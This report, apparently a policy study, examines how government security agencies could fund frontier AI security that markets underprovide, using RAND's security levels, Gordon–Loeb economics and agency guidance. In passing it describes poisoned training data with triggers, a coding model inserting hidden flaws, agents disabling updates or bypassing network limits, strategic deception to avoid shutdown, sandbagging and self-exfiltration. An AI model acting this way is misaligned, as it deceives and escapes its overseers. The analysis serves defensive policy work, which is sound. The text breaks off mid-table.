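# Government security agencies as funders of AI security that markets underprovide

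## What has to be protected, from whom, and which agencies could help

AI security is the protection of artificial intelligence systems against theft, sabotage and misbehaviour. Most of the money spent on it comes from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. A company has good reason to spend enough to protect its own revenue but little reason to spend more, even though a stolen or sabotaged model could harm people who never dealt with the company. Economists call such harm an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Externalities are a standard reason for state funding, and several state bodies already contribute advice, intelligence, testing or research money to AI security. Whether that help fits the problem depends on what a developer holds and who might try to steal or sabotage it.

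### What a frontier developer holds

Most discussion starts with a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), singles them out because they are the end product of the computing power, data and engineering that make a frontier model expensive. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since exceeded. A thief avoids that expense but still needs the model's architecture (its structure before training), which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it, which RAND priced at under half a cent for about 750 words of text. A leak also can't be undone. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had already leaked permanently,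 citing language models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

Model weights are easier to defend because they are large. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, so sending out a copy takes time and shows up in network traffic. Few employees need to read the weights directly. Most only need to query the model, and a developer can let them do so through an interface that doesn't give them the weights.

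Training methods are much harder to locate than model weights, because they sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) studies these methods, which it treats as the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. Some of the most valuable fit into a few sentences. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that an idea like the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. A thief with the chips, data and engineers to train models can use a stolen method in every later one, whereas a stolen weight file provides a single model that is ready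 to use. A criminal gang would therefore probably want the weights, while a rival state could use both.

Data and computing clusters matter at least as much to a saboteur as to a thief. Training data often comes from the public web or commercial vendors, so a developer only partly controls it, and others could tamper with it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an adversary who poisons the data so that the finished model leaks secrets when it meets a certain trigger. The cluster is a data centre full of specialised chips, which can't be stolen over a network, but an intruder could damage it or use it to run a model at the owner's expense.

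A rival can also copy a model's capabilities without breaking in or stealing the weights, by training another model on its outputs. RAND lists this technique, called distillation, among the attacks specific to AI, but the attacker may be a paying customer.

Both RAND studies focus on theft and mostly leave out sabotage. The US National Security Agency (NSA) defines the problem more broadly. Its *Super Intelligence Security Center*, until recently called the AI Security Center, describes the job as protecting systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". "Learning" covers poisoned data, and "revealing" covers theft. "Doing" could in principle cover a model that misbehaves without being tampered with, but the NSA then mentions digital attacks, thefts and damage, which suggests that it has human enemies in mind.

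### Three kinds of adversary

An outside attacker has no legitimate access and must find a way in, for instance by exploiting a software flaw, tricking an employee or compromising a supplier.

An insider threat is harm done by someone with legitimate access, such as a researcher or contractor. In practice, outsiders recruit insiders. RAND's catalogue of attack methods includes bribery, extortion and "candidate placement", in which the attacker gets an agent hired. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about much else but generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

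The remaining adversary is the model itself. A misaligned model pursues ends its developer did not intend, including through access the developer properly gave it. This differs from a model that serves as somebody's tool or leaks information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn, for example, that an internal coding assistant with wide access to a company's code may show users material they have no permission to see. A misaligned model, by contrast, needs no human adversary to exploit it, which is one reason defences built against spies may do little to stop it.

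### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND sorts attacks on weights into five tiers of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is the protection a system needs against the tier with the same number and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Tier | People and time | Budget | Level | Example of what the level should stop |
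|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security training, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 | A hobbyist tries the same trick on thousands of companies at once |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 | A freelance hacker probes a company for a server with an old, known flaw |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources | Up to $1 million | SL3 | A disgruntled researcher tries to copy the weights before quitting |
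| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year, with state infrastructure and legal cover | Up to $10 million | SL4 | A foreign intelligence service targets the developer as part of its normal work |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with methods years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 | A leading state makes the theft of the weights one of its few top priorities |

The measures get stricter at each level. SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication. SL2 includes keeping the weights on servers and off employees' laptops. SL3 adds a programme against insider threats and lets staff reach the weights only through software designed to make copying difficult. SL4 requires isolated storage and hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave. RAND is more cautious about SL5, saying such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations,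 whereas it says the lower levels "likely" stop their attackers.

RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so these operations are not exotic. The $10 million budget may understate the threat, because a state that has already built its tools and infrastructure pays far less for its next attack than a newcomer would. An OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation and ten times as many people.

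The upper half of the scale may be less reliable. RAND based it largely on interviews with 32 experts, only six of them government national security staff, and their views were similar for weak attackers but varied more for OC4 and OC5. Many of those with a national security background told RAND that most of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, so estimates based on publicly known cases will be too low. Of the 38 attack methods RAND catalogued, eight appear to be out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company's security team may never have knowingly encountered any of these eight, while an intelligence agency is much more likely to have done so, perhaps as the attacker.

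Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since applied the same five levels to training methods, and a developer could reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its methods. They add that some measures at the top two levels may be impossible without government help. Below, SL1 to SL5 refer to weights unless otherwise stated. The scale has no level for a misaligned model because it ranks attackers by their people, time and money.

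### Who holds secrets and who holds money

A developer that wants help from the state will find that knowledge of attackers and money for research mostly sit in different places.

The intelligence and cyber-defence agencies hold the relevant secrets. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and also defends the US government's most sensitive networks, so it sees how foreign services break in. Its AI centre aims to detect and counter vulnerabilities, build partnerships with industry and experts, and develop and promote good security practice. Funding outside research is not one of its stated aims, although the NSA funds some university security research through other channels. The centre's formal mission covers only national security systems and the companies that supply the armed forces. That includes a developer with Pentagon contracts, but one that sells only to the public has a weaker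 claim to the centre's help, even if the NSA also speaks of defending the nation's AI in general.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre is in a similar position. It is part of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, and does its public work on cyber defence. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security. It can receive classified intelligence, but it mostly protects civilian federal networks and sends warnings and advice to everyone else.

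An executive order of June 2026 gave the American agencies more to do. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives priority to the cyber defence of national security, military and civilian federal systems. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the NSA, CISA and the Treasury are also to develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA will use to decide which new models count as frontier models. Participation is voluntary for the companies. The state would then also hold secret judgements about developers' own products, based on a test that outsiders cannot inspect.

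Defence and intelligence funders hold most of the research money. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research for the Pentagon, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does so for the US intelligence agencies. Both set a technical problem, invite proposals and pay universities and companies to work on it. They can use classified knowledge to choose problems, and can restrict who sees the results. Neither is responsible for guarding private companies' networks.

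AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also gives research grants. Its American counterpart is NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), long known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISSI's listed functions do not include giving grants, and it holds no secrets of its own. Its duties include voluntary agreements with developers, help with voluntary standards, and unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, such as those useful for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It has to work with the defence and intelligence agencies on anything classified. Its main asset is its access to AI companies, because it is the government's designated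 point of contact for those that agree to have their models tested.

A shortage of public money for technology can hardly explain the missing grants. CAISI, the testing centre, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Department of Commerce. NIST recently reported that the department had signed letters of intent for $874 million in incentives under the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises the semiconductor industry. Congress and the administration have chosen to support chips that way and have given CAISI a different job.

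### Why American agencies now write "Super Intelligence"

The American bodies appear under two sets of names because of the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. As far as the law permits, the order requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. Regulations, contracts and grants issued earlier can keep the old wording. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* gives the full text.

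The NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center, and CAISI became CAISSI, its second new name in under a year and a half. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025, when FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its primary role as more or less unchanged. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office is now the Super Intelligence Office, and ExecutiveGov reported that its existing programmes and dealings with industry also continue as before. The Super Intelligence Force, however, is a new body, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advancing AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

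For now, the order defines "Super Intelligence" as the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. The president's science adviser has 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a new legal definition.

This report uses "AI" rather than "Super Intelligence", the term Trump told federal agencies to use. Researchers already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* pointed to the likely confusion. The new term would be especially confusing in a discussion of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass casualties or of lasting loss of human control over AI systems, because readers need to know whether a claim concerns today's models or that hypothetical system. The report uses the new official names only to identify particular offices.

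## Why developers spend too little on security

A simple economic model shows how the externality leads developers to spend too little on security and what makes the shortfall bigger. Nobody can measure the shortfall directly, because no one knows what a developer would spend if it counted everyone's losses.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, professors at the University of Maryland, published the model in 2002. They wanted to know how much an organisation should spend to protect a given set of information. Call the spending z. The organisation faces a probability v of a breach if it spends nothing, and loses an amount L if a breach happens. A further number, α, describes how much protection each dollar buys. Gordon and Loeb considered a range of ways in which spending might reduce risk, and in one of the simplest the probability of a breach is

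v / (αz + 1)

With no spending, the risk equals v. It falls as spending rises, but more and more slowly. If α is 0.1 per $1 million, the first $10 million halves the risk, the next halving takes another $20 million, and the one after that takes another $40 million.

The organisation's total expected cost is the expected loss plus the spending itself:

vL / (αz + 1) + z

To make this as small as possible, it should keep spending until the last dollar cuts the expected loss by exactly one dollar. That happens when αvL / (αz + 1)² = 1, and solving for z gives the best level of spending:

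z* = (√(vLα) − 1) / α

If vLα is 1 or less, even the first dollar spent on protection saves no more than a dollar, so the best choice is to spend nothing. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where Gordon and Loeb taught, summarised their main result as advice that firms should spend only a small fraction of the expected loss.

That advice is sound for a firm that bears the whole loss, but it leads a firm that bears only a small part of the loss to spend far too little.

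### An illustrative example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a developer that spends nothing on security has a 20% chance of having its model weights stolen, and α is 0.1 per $1 million. A theft would cost the developer $5 billion in lost business. The total cost to society, including the developer's loss, would be $100 billion, because the thief could use the model for cyberattacks or worse.

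| | Company counts only its own loss | Company counts everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss counted | $5 billion | $100 billion |
| Best spending | $90 million | about $437 million |
| Remaining risk of a breach | 2% | 0.45% |
| Expected loss to the company | $100 million | $22 million |
| Expected loss to everyone | $2 billion | $447 million |

Raising security spending from $90 million to $437 million would cost the company $347 million and save it only $78 million in expected losses. Its managers would be right, from the shareholders' point of view, to refuse. But the same $347 million would prevent about $1.55 billion in expected losses for society as a whole.

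The total loss is 20 times the private loss, but the best level of spending is only about five times as high, because each further cut in risk costs more than the one before.

A state could close the gap by paying a fixed share of every dollar the company spends on security. If the state pays a share s, a dollar of security costs the company only 1 − s, and the company keeps spending until the last dollar cuts its own expected loss by that amount. It will stop at the right point for everyone if 1 − s equals the private loss divided by the total loss. The matching subsidy rate is therefore

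s = 1 − private loss / total loss

which here is 1 − 5/100, or 95%. Neither v nor α appears in this result, so the state wouldn't need to know how well security spending works. It would need to know how the losses divide.

With a 95% subsidy, the state would pay about $415 million of the $437 million and the company would pay $22 million, down from the $90 million it would have spent without help. About $68 million of public money would therefore replace the company's own. Additionality, the share of funded work that would not have been done without the funding, would be about 84%. The state could get the same security for about $330 million by subsidising only what the company spends above $90 million. But it would then have to know what the company would have spent anyway, and the company would have an incentive to understate that figure.

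The shortfall gets worse when protection is expensive. If each dollar buys a hundredth as much protection as before (α = 0.001 per $1 million) and everything else stays the same, the company does best to spend nothing. Spending about $3.5 billion would be best for everyone, and would cut the risk from 20% to about 4.5%. A developer could therefore be careful about ordinary security and still have no commercial reason to start on the hardest kind.

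### What the model leaves out

The Gordon–Loeb model assumes that attackers do not respond to defences or to the value of the target. Real attackers respond to both, so v will rise as AI models become more useful to steal. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) extended the model to cover, among other things, limits on how far a defender can change the probability of attack, and attacks that defences divert to somebody else. Diversion matters when several developers hold similar models. If one company's defences send a thief to a weaker rival, the company has protected itself without making anyone else much safer, and may even have spent more than was useful to society. Public money then does more good at the least protected developer than at the best protected one.

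Protection also tends to increase in large steps as spending rises, whereas the formula assumes a smooth curve. An extra $50 million may achieve very little against a foreign intelligence service if one careless supplier still has access to the network.

The size of the total loss is a guess, because no one has seen the theft of a frontier model lead to a catastrophe. The formula is fairly insensitive to this guess, since doubling the total loss to $200 billion raises the best level of spending by only about 42%. Harms that money can't express are a bigger problem, because an expected-cost calculation needs a price for mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control, and any price is open to dispute.

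Such harms also weaken the most obvious remedy, which is to make the company pay for the damage it causes. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when its assets would not cover the claims against it, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) includes this among the reasons why firms take too little care. Once a possible accident is large enough to bankrupt the company, making it larger adds nothing to the company's own loss. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew on 272 specialists, noted that if powerful AI led to human extinction, nobody would be left to hold the developer liable. The same expert thought that private profits and shared harms pushed developers to rush and to underinvest in safety. This was one person's comment and not a finding of the study, but it follows from the limit on what a company can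 lose.

### How competition changes the calculation

The argument so far assumes that the developer has no competitors. A developer with rivals also has to consider the time that security takes. Strict isolation of a training cluster means researchers can't easily move code in and out, and tighter access rules mean fewer people can work on a problem. If a competitor releases a better model in the meantime, the lost sales may far exceed the security budget. Trout describes frontier AI companies as being in an existential race for market share, which gives them reason to spend research money on capabilities at the expense of safety.

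Competition can also improve safety, at least for the kinds of failure that customers notice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each agency can pay for extra safety training. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others, so in the model the agencies generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profits.

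The provider at the top of the chain, by contrast, invests first and then bargains with each agency over the fee. Some of the benefit of a safer model stays with the agencies and their customers, so the provider may invest too little because it isn't paid for the full benefit. One of the cost formulas in Tsoy's model has the same mathematical form as one of Gordon and Loeb's, with safety training data in place of security spending. However, Tsoy excluded catastrophic risks, so the encouraging result about competition applies to the bad legal advice but not to a stolen model.

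Trout makes a similar distinction between accidents that harm a product's buyers and accidents that harm bystanders. Buyers can complain, sue or go elsewhere. Bystanders have no contract to cancel, and he concludes that markets provide too little discipline for catastrophic accidents of this kind. (Trout works for an AI insurance company and argues for compulsory insurance against catastrophes, so he has an interest in the conclusion. The distinction itself is a standard one.)

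Developers also spend too little on security research because most of its cost comes at the start and other companies can use the results. Suppose a new method for detecting tampered models costs $50 million to develop and would be worth $20 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $100 million, but no single company would pay for it. They could share the cost, though each would prefer to let the others pay. Keeping the method secret would limit free-riding but leave the other four developers unprotected.

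Trout compares a serious AI accident to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, and expects it to damage the whole industry's reputation. The company that caused the accident would therefore bear only part of the commercial harm.

### Don't companies guard their secrets anyway?

One obvious objection to the claim that developers spend too little on security is that their interests largely coincide with the public's. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and a company whose weights are stolen loses its product. Any defence that keeps out a commercial rival should also keep out a terrorist group, so the public benefits without paying for it.

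Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and strictly limited the use of its development computers. A company spokesperson described these steps in December 2026, according to *חשש בארה"ב*, a report by the Israeli news outlet ynet. Six weeks is a long delay in this industry. In Stanford FSI's panel discussion *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra put the lead over Chinese models at six to nine months, so a six-week delay would use up between 15% and 23% of it.

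The thefts that harm a developer most are not always the ones that harm others most. If a competitor steals a model's weights and sells a cheaper copy, the developer loses customers. If a foreign intelligence service secretly runs the model to find weaknesses in power grids, the developer may lose no customers and may never learn of the theft. The developer's loss also shrinks quickly when rivals are only months behind, because an old model soon has little commercial value. The danger to others may last longer, although it too will shrink if equally capable models become freely available.

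If this reasoning is right, we would expect developers to protect themselves reasonably well against criminals and disloyal employees, but much less well against states. On RAND's scale, they would get to about SL3 and be slow to go further.

In early December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's security level 3 (SL-3). It relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters, in a report carried by Daily Sabah, said it could not verify the account. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", Gupta reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

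Other evidence supports this account. Earlier in 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* had described the security of frontier developers as broadly equivalent to SL3. It also mentioned a reported breach in April, in which an unauthorised group used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access but did not steal its weights. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced methods, and said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level. This is probably the best evidence, because a company has little to gain from exaggerating its own weaknesses, although Anthropic also wants more government help.

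Companies may have low security because they spend too little, because they need more time, or because they lack knowledge that only governments have. In the Financial Times account, Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the companies "could do a lot more" and should be required to. Rosen emphasised that they needed classified threat assessments and specialised expertise from the government. If Neuberger is right, the problem is mostly one of incentives, which money or legal requirements could change. But if companies lack the information they need, as Rosen suggested, even a developer with an unlimited budget could prepare for the wrong attack.

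Neuberger's view has some historical support. When RAND (2024) announced its study of model weights, it listed priority measures such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access and starting insider-threat programmes. RAND estimated that developers could put all of them in place within a year, but none was in wide use. Companies have apparently improved since then, but the delay is hard to explain by a lack of classified knowledge, because the techniques were not secret.

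The delay might continue because the remedies could slow the development of new models. Rosen said this of her own proposals, which were to isolate systems from outside networks, control suppliers more tightly and give employees less access. The Greek news outlet Protothema likewise said that tighter security could slow companies racing to build more powerful systems. A developer in that race might reject a security measure it could afford because of the time it would lose.

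### What experts consider important but difficult

In *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked which research would most reduce serious harm from AI. They divided the field into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew. Only 53 did so, between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of those who gave their background were academics, and only one worked primarily for a government.

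The respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. The importance score measured how strongly they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, which the survey defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability score measured how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

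Many areas scored well on both importance and tractability. Monitoring of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), for example, scored 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability. But of the ten areas with the largest gap between the two scores, six were in cybersecurity or infrastructure protection. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that this work probably needs larger programmes lasting several years.

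That is a plausible reading, but a low tractability score can have another cause. If developers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars on access control, another $10 million will change little, however easy the work is. The survey had no question about who was already funding each area, so its results can't separate neglected work from expensive work. Only three to nine people rated each of the areas with the widest gaps, so one more respondent could have changed the order.

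*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) addresses incentives more directly. It draws on consultations with more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. After a round of interviews, 14 people scored possible priorities by importance in a workshop, and seven others judged how difficult each would be. The study then calculated each priority's cost-effectiveness from its importance, the effort it would take and how much others were already doing.

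In the chapter on partnerships between governments and developers, which ranked sixth for importance, the authors argue that market forces don't give companies enough incentive to provide protection at the level of national security. Each extra layer of security costs a company much more than the last, while benefits such as a lower risk to national security spread across society. This is the expensive case in the Gordon–Loeb example, where the company's best choice was to spend nothing.

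The chapter estimates that developers can reach SL3 within about a year and SL4 within two to three years through private investment. It estimates at least five years for SL5 and considers help from national security agencies essential, partly because SL5 may need facilities that only a state could build. The case for public money is therefore strongest at SL5. By the chapter's estimate, companies have the means to reach SL4, but they may not see a reason to use them.

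The diagnosis is the view of authors who are experts on the subject, and the workshop did not vote on it. Gil Gekker and two of his co-authors also have a financial interest, because they work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI developers and could sell more of its services if governments followed the recommendations. The authors disclose this, and RAND put the study through independent review. Anyone can check their economic argument, but the case for their SL4 and SL5 timetable depends on their credentials.

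In studies by Gekker and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues, heavy engineering, such as specialised hardware to protect weights, ranks high for importance but low for what a modest effort can achieve. The workshop's most cost-effective ideas were cheaper, including a shared library of security guidance and better specifications for testing defences.

### Which security work has a commercial buyer

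Some of this work needs no help from the state because customers already want it. A bank buying an AI model wants to know who can see its data and whether the software contains tampered components, and it can refuse to buy until it gets satisfactory answers. Investors have noticed this demand. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, bought Protect AI, which sells tools for securing AI models, and that another start-up in the field completed a successful funding round.

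The table shows the nine areas that O'Brien and colleagues listed as important but hard to advance. The last column is a judgement about who has a commercial reason to pay, based on who would bear the loss.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Who has a reason to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and hardened interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | Customers and developers, against criminals |
| Supply-chain integrity | 4.57 | 3.00 | Customers, who use the same components |
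| Confidential computing (hardware that shields data while in use) | 4.57 | 3.43 | Cloud customers, for their own data |
| Protection of weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | Developers, up to the commercial value of the weights |
| Detection of altered models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | Customers, for faults that affect them |
| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 | Developers, where it makes products more reliable |
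| Training models on the work of people assisted by weaker models | 4.00 | 3.22 | Developers, where it makes models more useful |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out | 4.00 | 2.75 | No obvious buyer |
| Getting a model to reveal what it knows but does not report | 4.25 | 3.25 | Developers in part, but few customers |

Customers pay for access control that keeps out criminal gangs, but far fewer will pay for access control that keeps out a foreign intelligence service willing to spend years on an attack. A hospital won't pay ten times as much for an AI service so that the developer can protect its model weights from such an attack. Similarly, cloud customers pay for confidential computing hardware that hides their data from the cloud company, but they have no particular reason to pay for a version that hides the developer's weights from a state.

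This affects how much government funding adds. If a government pays for ordinary access control, much of its money will probably replace spending that customers would have demanded anyway. Funding the same technique at SL5 would replace almost no private spending.

Developers may also underfund some research because they would prefer not to know the answer. O'Brien and colleagues note that a company can have an incentive to understate what its model can do to satisfy a regulator. This gives it less reason to fund research into hidden capabilities, including whether a model deliberately performs badly in tests. Companies still do some of this research, and the survey names Anthropic as an example. Sixteen respondents rated this area, more than rated any other, and they scored it 4.38 for importance and 4.25 for tractability. They thought $10 million would make a noticeable difference here,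 unlike in secure hardware, and an ordinary research grant could cover that amount.

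## Published guidance from national security agencies

Published guidance is the cheapest form of state support for AI security. An agency writes down what it knows about attackers and how to stop them, and any developer can use the advice for free. The agency pays for its staff's time, and its costs don't rise with the number of readers. Developers receive no money or staff, and they can ignore the advice.

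The main US publishers of guidance are the NSA and CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency. They often write it with their counterparts in the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK). Most of it is general advice, but warnings about a current threat, such as an official advisory on distillation, are closer to intelligence sharing.

### Guidance for organisations that run other companies' models

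The NSA founded its AI Security Center in September 2023. Seven months later the centre published its first guidance, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is for organisations that run AI systems "designed and developed by another entity" on their own premises or in a private cloud. It refers readers to an earlier set of guidelines for advice on designing and developing models. The NSA (2024) said the guidance was mainly for defence contractors and the owners of national security systems, which handle classified or military information, but that others could use it too.

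Much of the advice is ordinary good practice, such as installing updates, keeping logs and hiring outsiders to test the defences. Some of it is specific to AI. Operators should ask the developer for a threat model, which describes how someone might attack the system, and should inspect an imported model in an isolated environment before using it. For organisations that run a model themselves, and so hold a copy of its weights, the advice is to require two people for access to the weights, encrypt them, store them in a separate restricted zone and, where feasible, protect the hardware against side channels, such as radio signals that reveal what a chip is doing.

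A frontier developer could use the same list. Isolated storage, for example, is one of RAND's requirements for SL4. But the guidance sets no target level of protection. It recommends that readers adapt the measures to the adversaries they expect, which is hard for a company that doesn't know which intelligence services are interested in it.

In May 2025 the NSA (2025) and its partners published guidance on protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use. It covers tampering in the data supply chain, deliberate poisoning, and data drift (a change in incoming data that makes a model less accurate). In *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems*, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reviewed the guidance's ten recommendations, which include recording where data came from, signing each revision so that nobody can alter it unnoticed, and getting dataset suppliers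 to certify that their data is free from compromise. The firm pointed out that these practices are not specific to AI. A frontier developer's security team would know most of them already, and a company that collects text from millions of websites has no supplier to certify that data.

Later documents were mostly written for the same readers. In December 2025 the NSA and others published advice on using AI in operational technology, the systems that run machinery in places such as power stations and factories. Guidance on the AI supply chain followed in March 2026, for organisations that deploy or buy AI, according to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*. Some recent advice mentions AI but is not about securing AI systems. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) describes an NSA guide to defending ordinary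 networks against attackers who use AI. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* covers CISA's updated guide to threats from people inside an organisation.

### How the NSA centre defines its task

The topics fit the centre's definition of AI security, which is mainly about attacks, thefts and damage. The NSA says the purpose is to ensure the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and services. These are the traditional goals of computer security, which are to keep secrets secret, prevent unauthorised changes and keep the system working.

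An AI system can meet all three goals and still do the wrong thing. Suppose a coding model learned in training to add hidden flaws that make its software unsafe. Its weights are still secret, nobody has tampered with them, and the service is running normally. A check for theft or tampering would not detect the problem.

The centre has never dealt only with human adversaries, since it also covers data drift, which can happen without one. But until 2026, its main publications contained little guidance for developers worried about a misaligned model.

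### The 2026 guidance on AI agents

In April 2026 the NSA (2026) announced guidance on AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre led the writing of this guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), and agencies from all the Five Eyes countries took part. The guidance is for government, critical infrastructure and industry, including organisations that design and develop agents.

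The agencies' main advice is never to give an AI agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They tell organisations to start small, keep people in charge and assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. In a passage that ASIS International quoted, they also advise putting risk containment ahead of efficiency. The UK centre gave similar advice in a shorter text for businesses, which New Business reposted.

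The Australian centre and its partners also deal directly with misaligned behaviour. An agent told to keep a system running might disable security updates to avoid restarts. They add that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, for example by misrepresenting their actions to avoid being shut down. However, a person is behind the harm in the example that opens this discussion. A malicious insider asks an agent that installs updates to "clean up" the firewall logs as well, and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. The comparison of an agent to an insider threat likewise refers to an agent that an attacker has compromised.

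A frontier developer could hardly follow the advice about low-risk tasks, because it has to train and test agents on difficult work before it can sell them. Many other readers had also moved beyond low-risk tasks already. According to the guidance itself, agents increasingly support essential work in defence and critical infrastructure.

### The first guidance written mainly for developers

On 16 October 2026, CAISSI, the NSA's centre and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. It is meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The ten practices are voluntary and cover how to prepare for, detect, respond to, recover from and report incidents.

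The document introduces the term "control incident" for cases in which an agent takes a significant action that nobody instructed and that breaks the operator's limits. Examples in NSA (2026) include agents that bypass network restrictions or move sensitive data to places where it shouldn't be. Unlike an ordinary cyber incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates in the AI system. The definition excludes cases in which an attacker tricked the agent with hidden instructions or planted a backdoor in the model, because the agencies count the resulting actions as instructed. It therefore isolates the kind of failure that a defence against thieves and saboteurs is most likely to miss.

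This document also draws on different expertise. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that it uses established methods for handling cyber incidents and CAISI's experience testing frontier models. Knowledge of foreign hackers would have been less useful for this guidance.

One critic thought the agencies had paid too much attention to developers. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counted roughly 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions, which four developers had disclosed between July and October 2026. In about half, the actions reached an outside party. None of those outsiders was training or testing an agent, so the document wasn't written for them. His company sells security services to such organisations, but his complaint identifies a real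 gap, because outsiders who are harmed have no instructions of their own and depend on the developer to warn them.

NIST, the standards institute that includes CAISI, will also adapt its main incident-response guide for AI and may add a section on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### What free advice can change

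In the Gordon–Loeb model, good advice raises α, the protection each dollar buys, but doesn't change L, the loss the company counts. The table below uses the previous section's invented example, in which a theft costs the developer $5 billion and society $100 billion, and assumes that guidance doubles α.

| | Company's best spending | Remaining risk | Best spending for everyone | Remaining risk |
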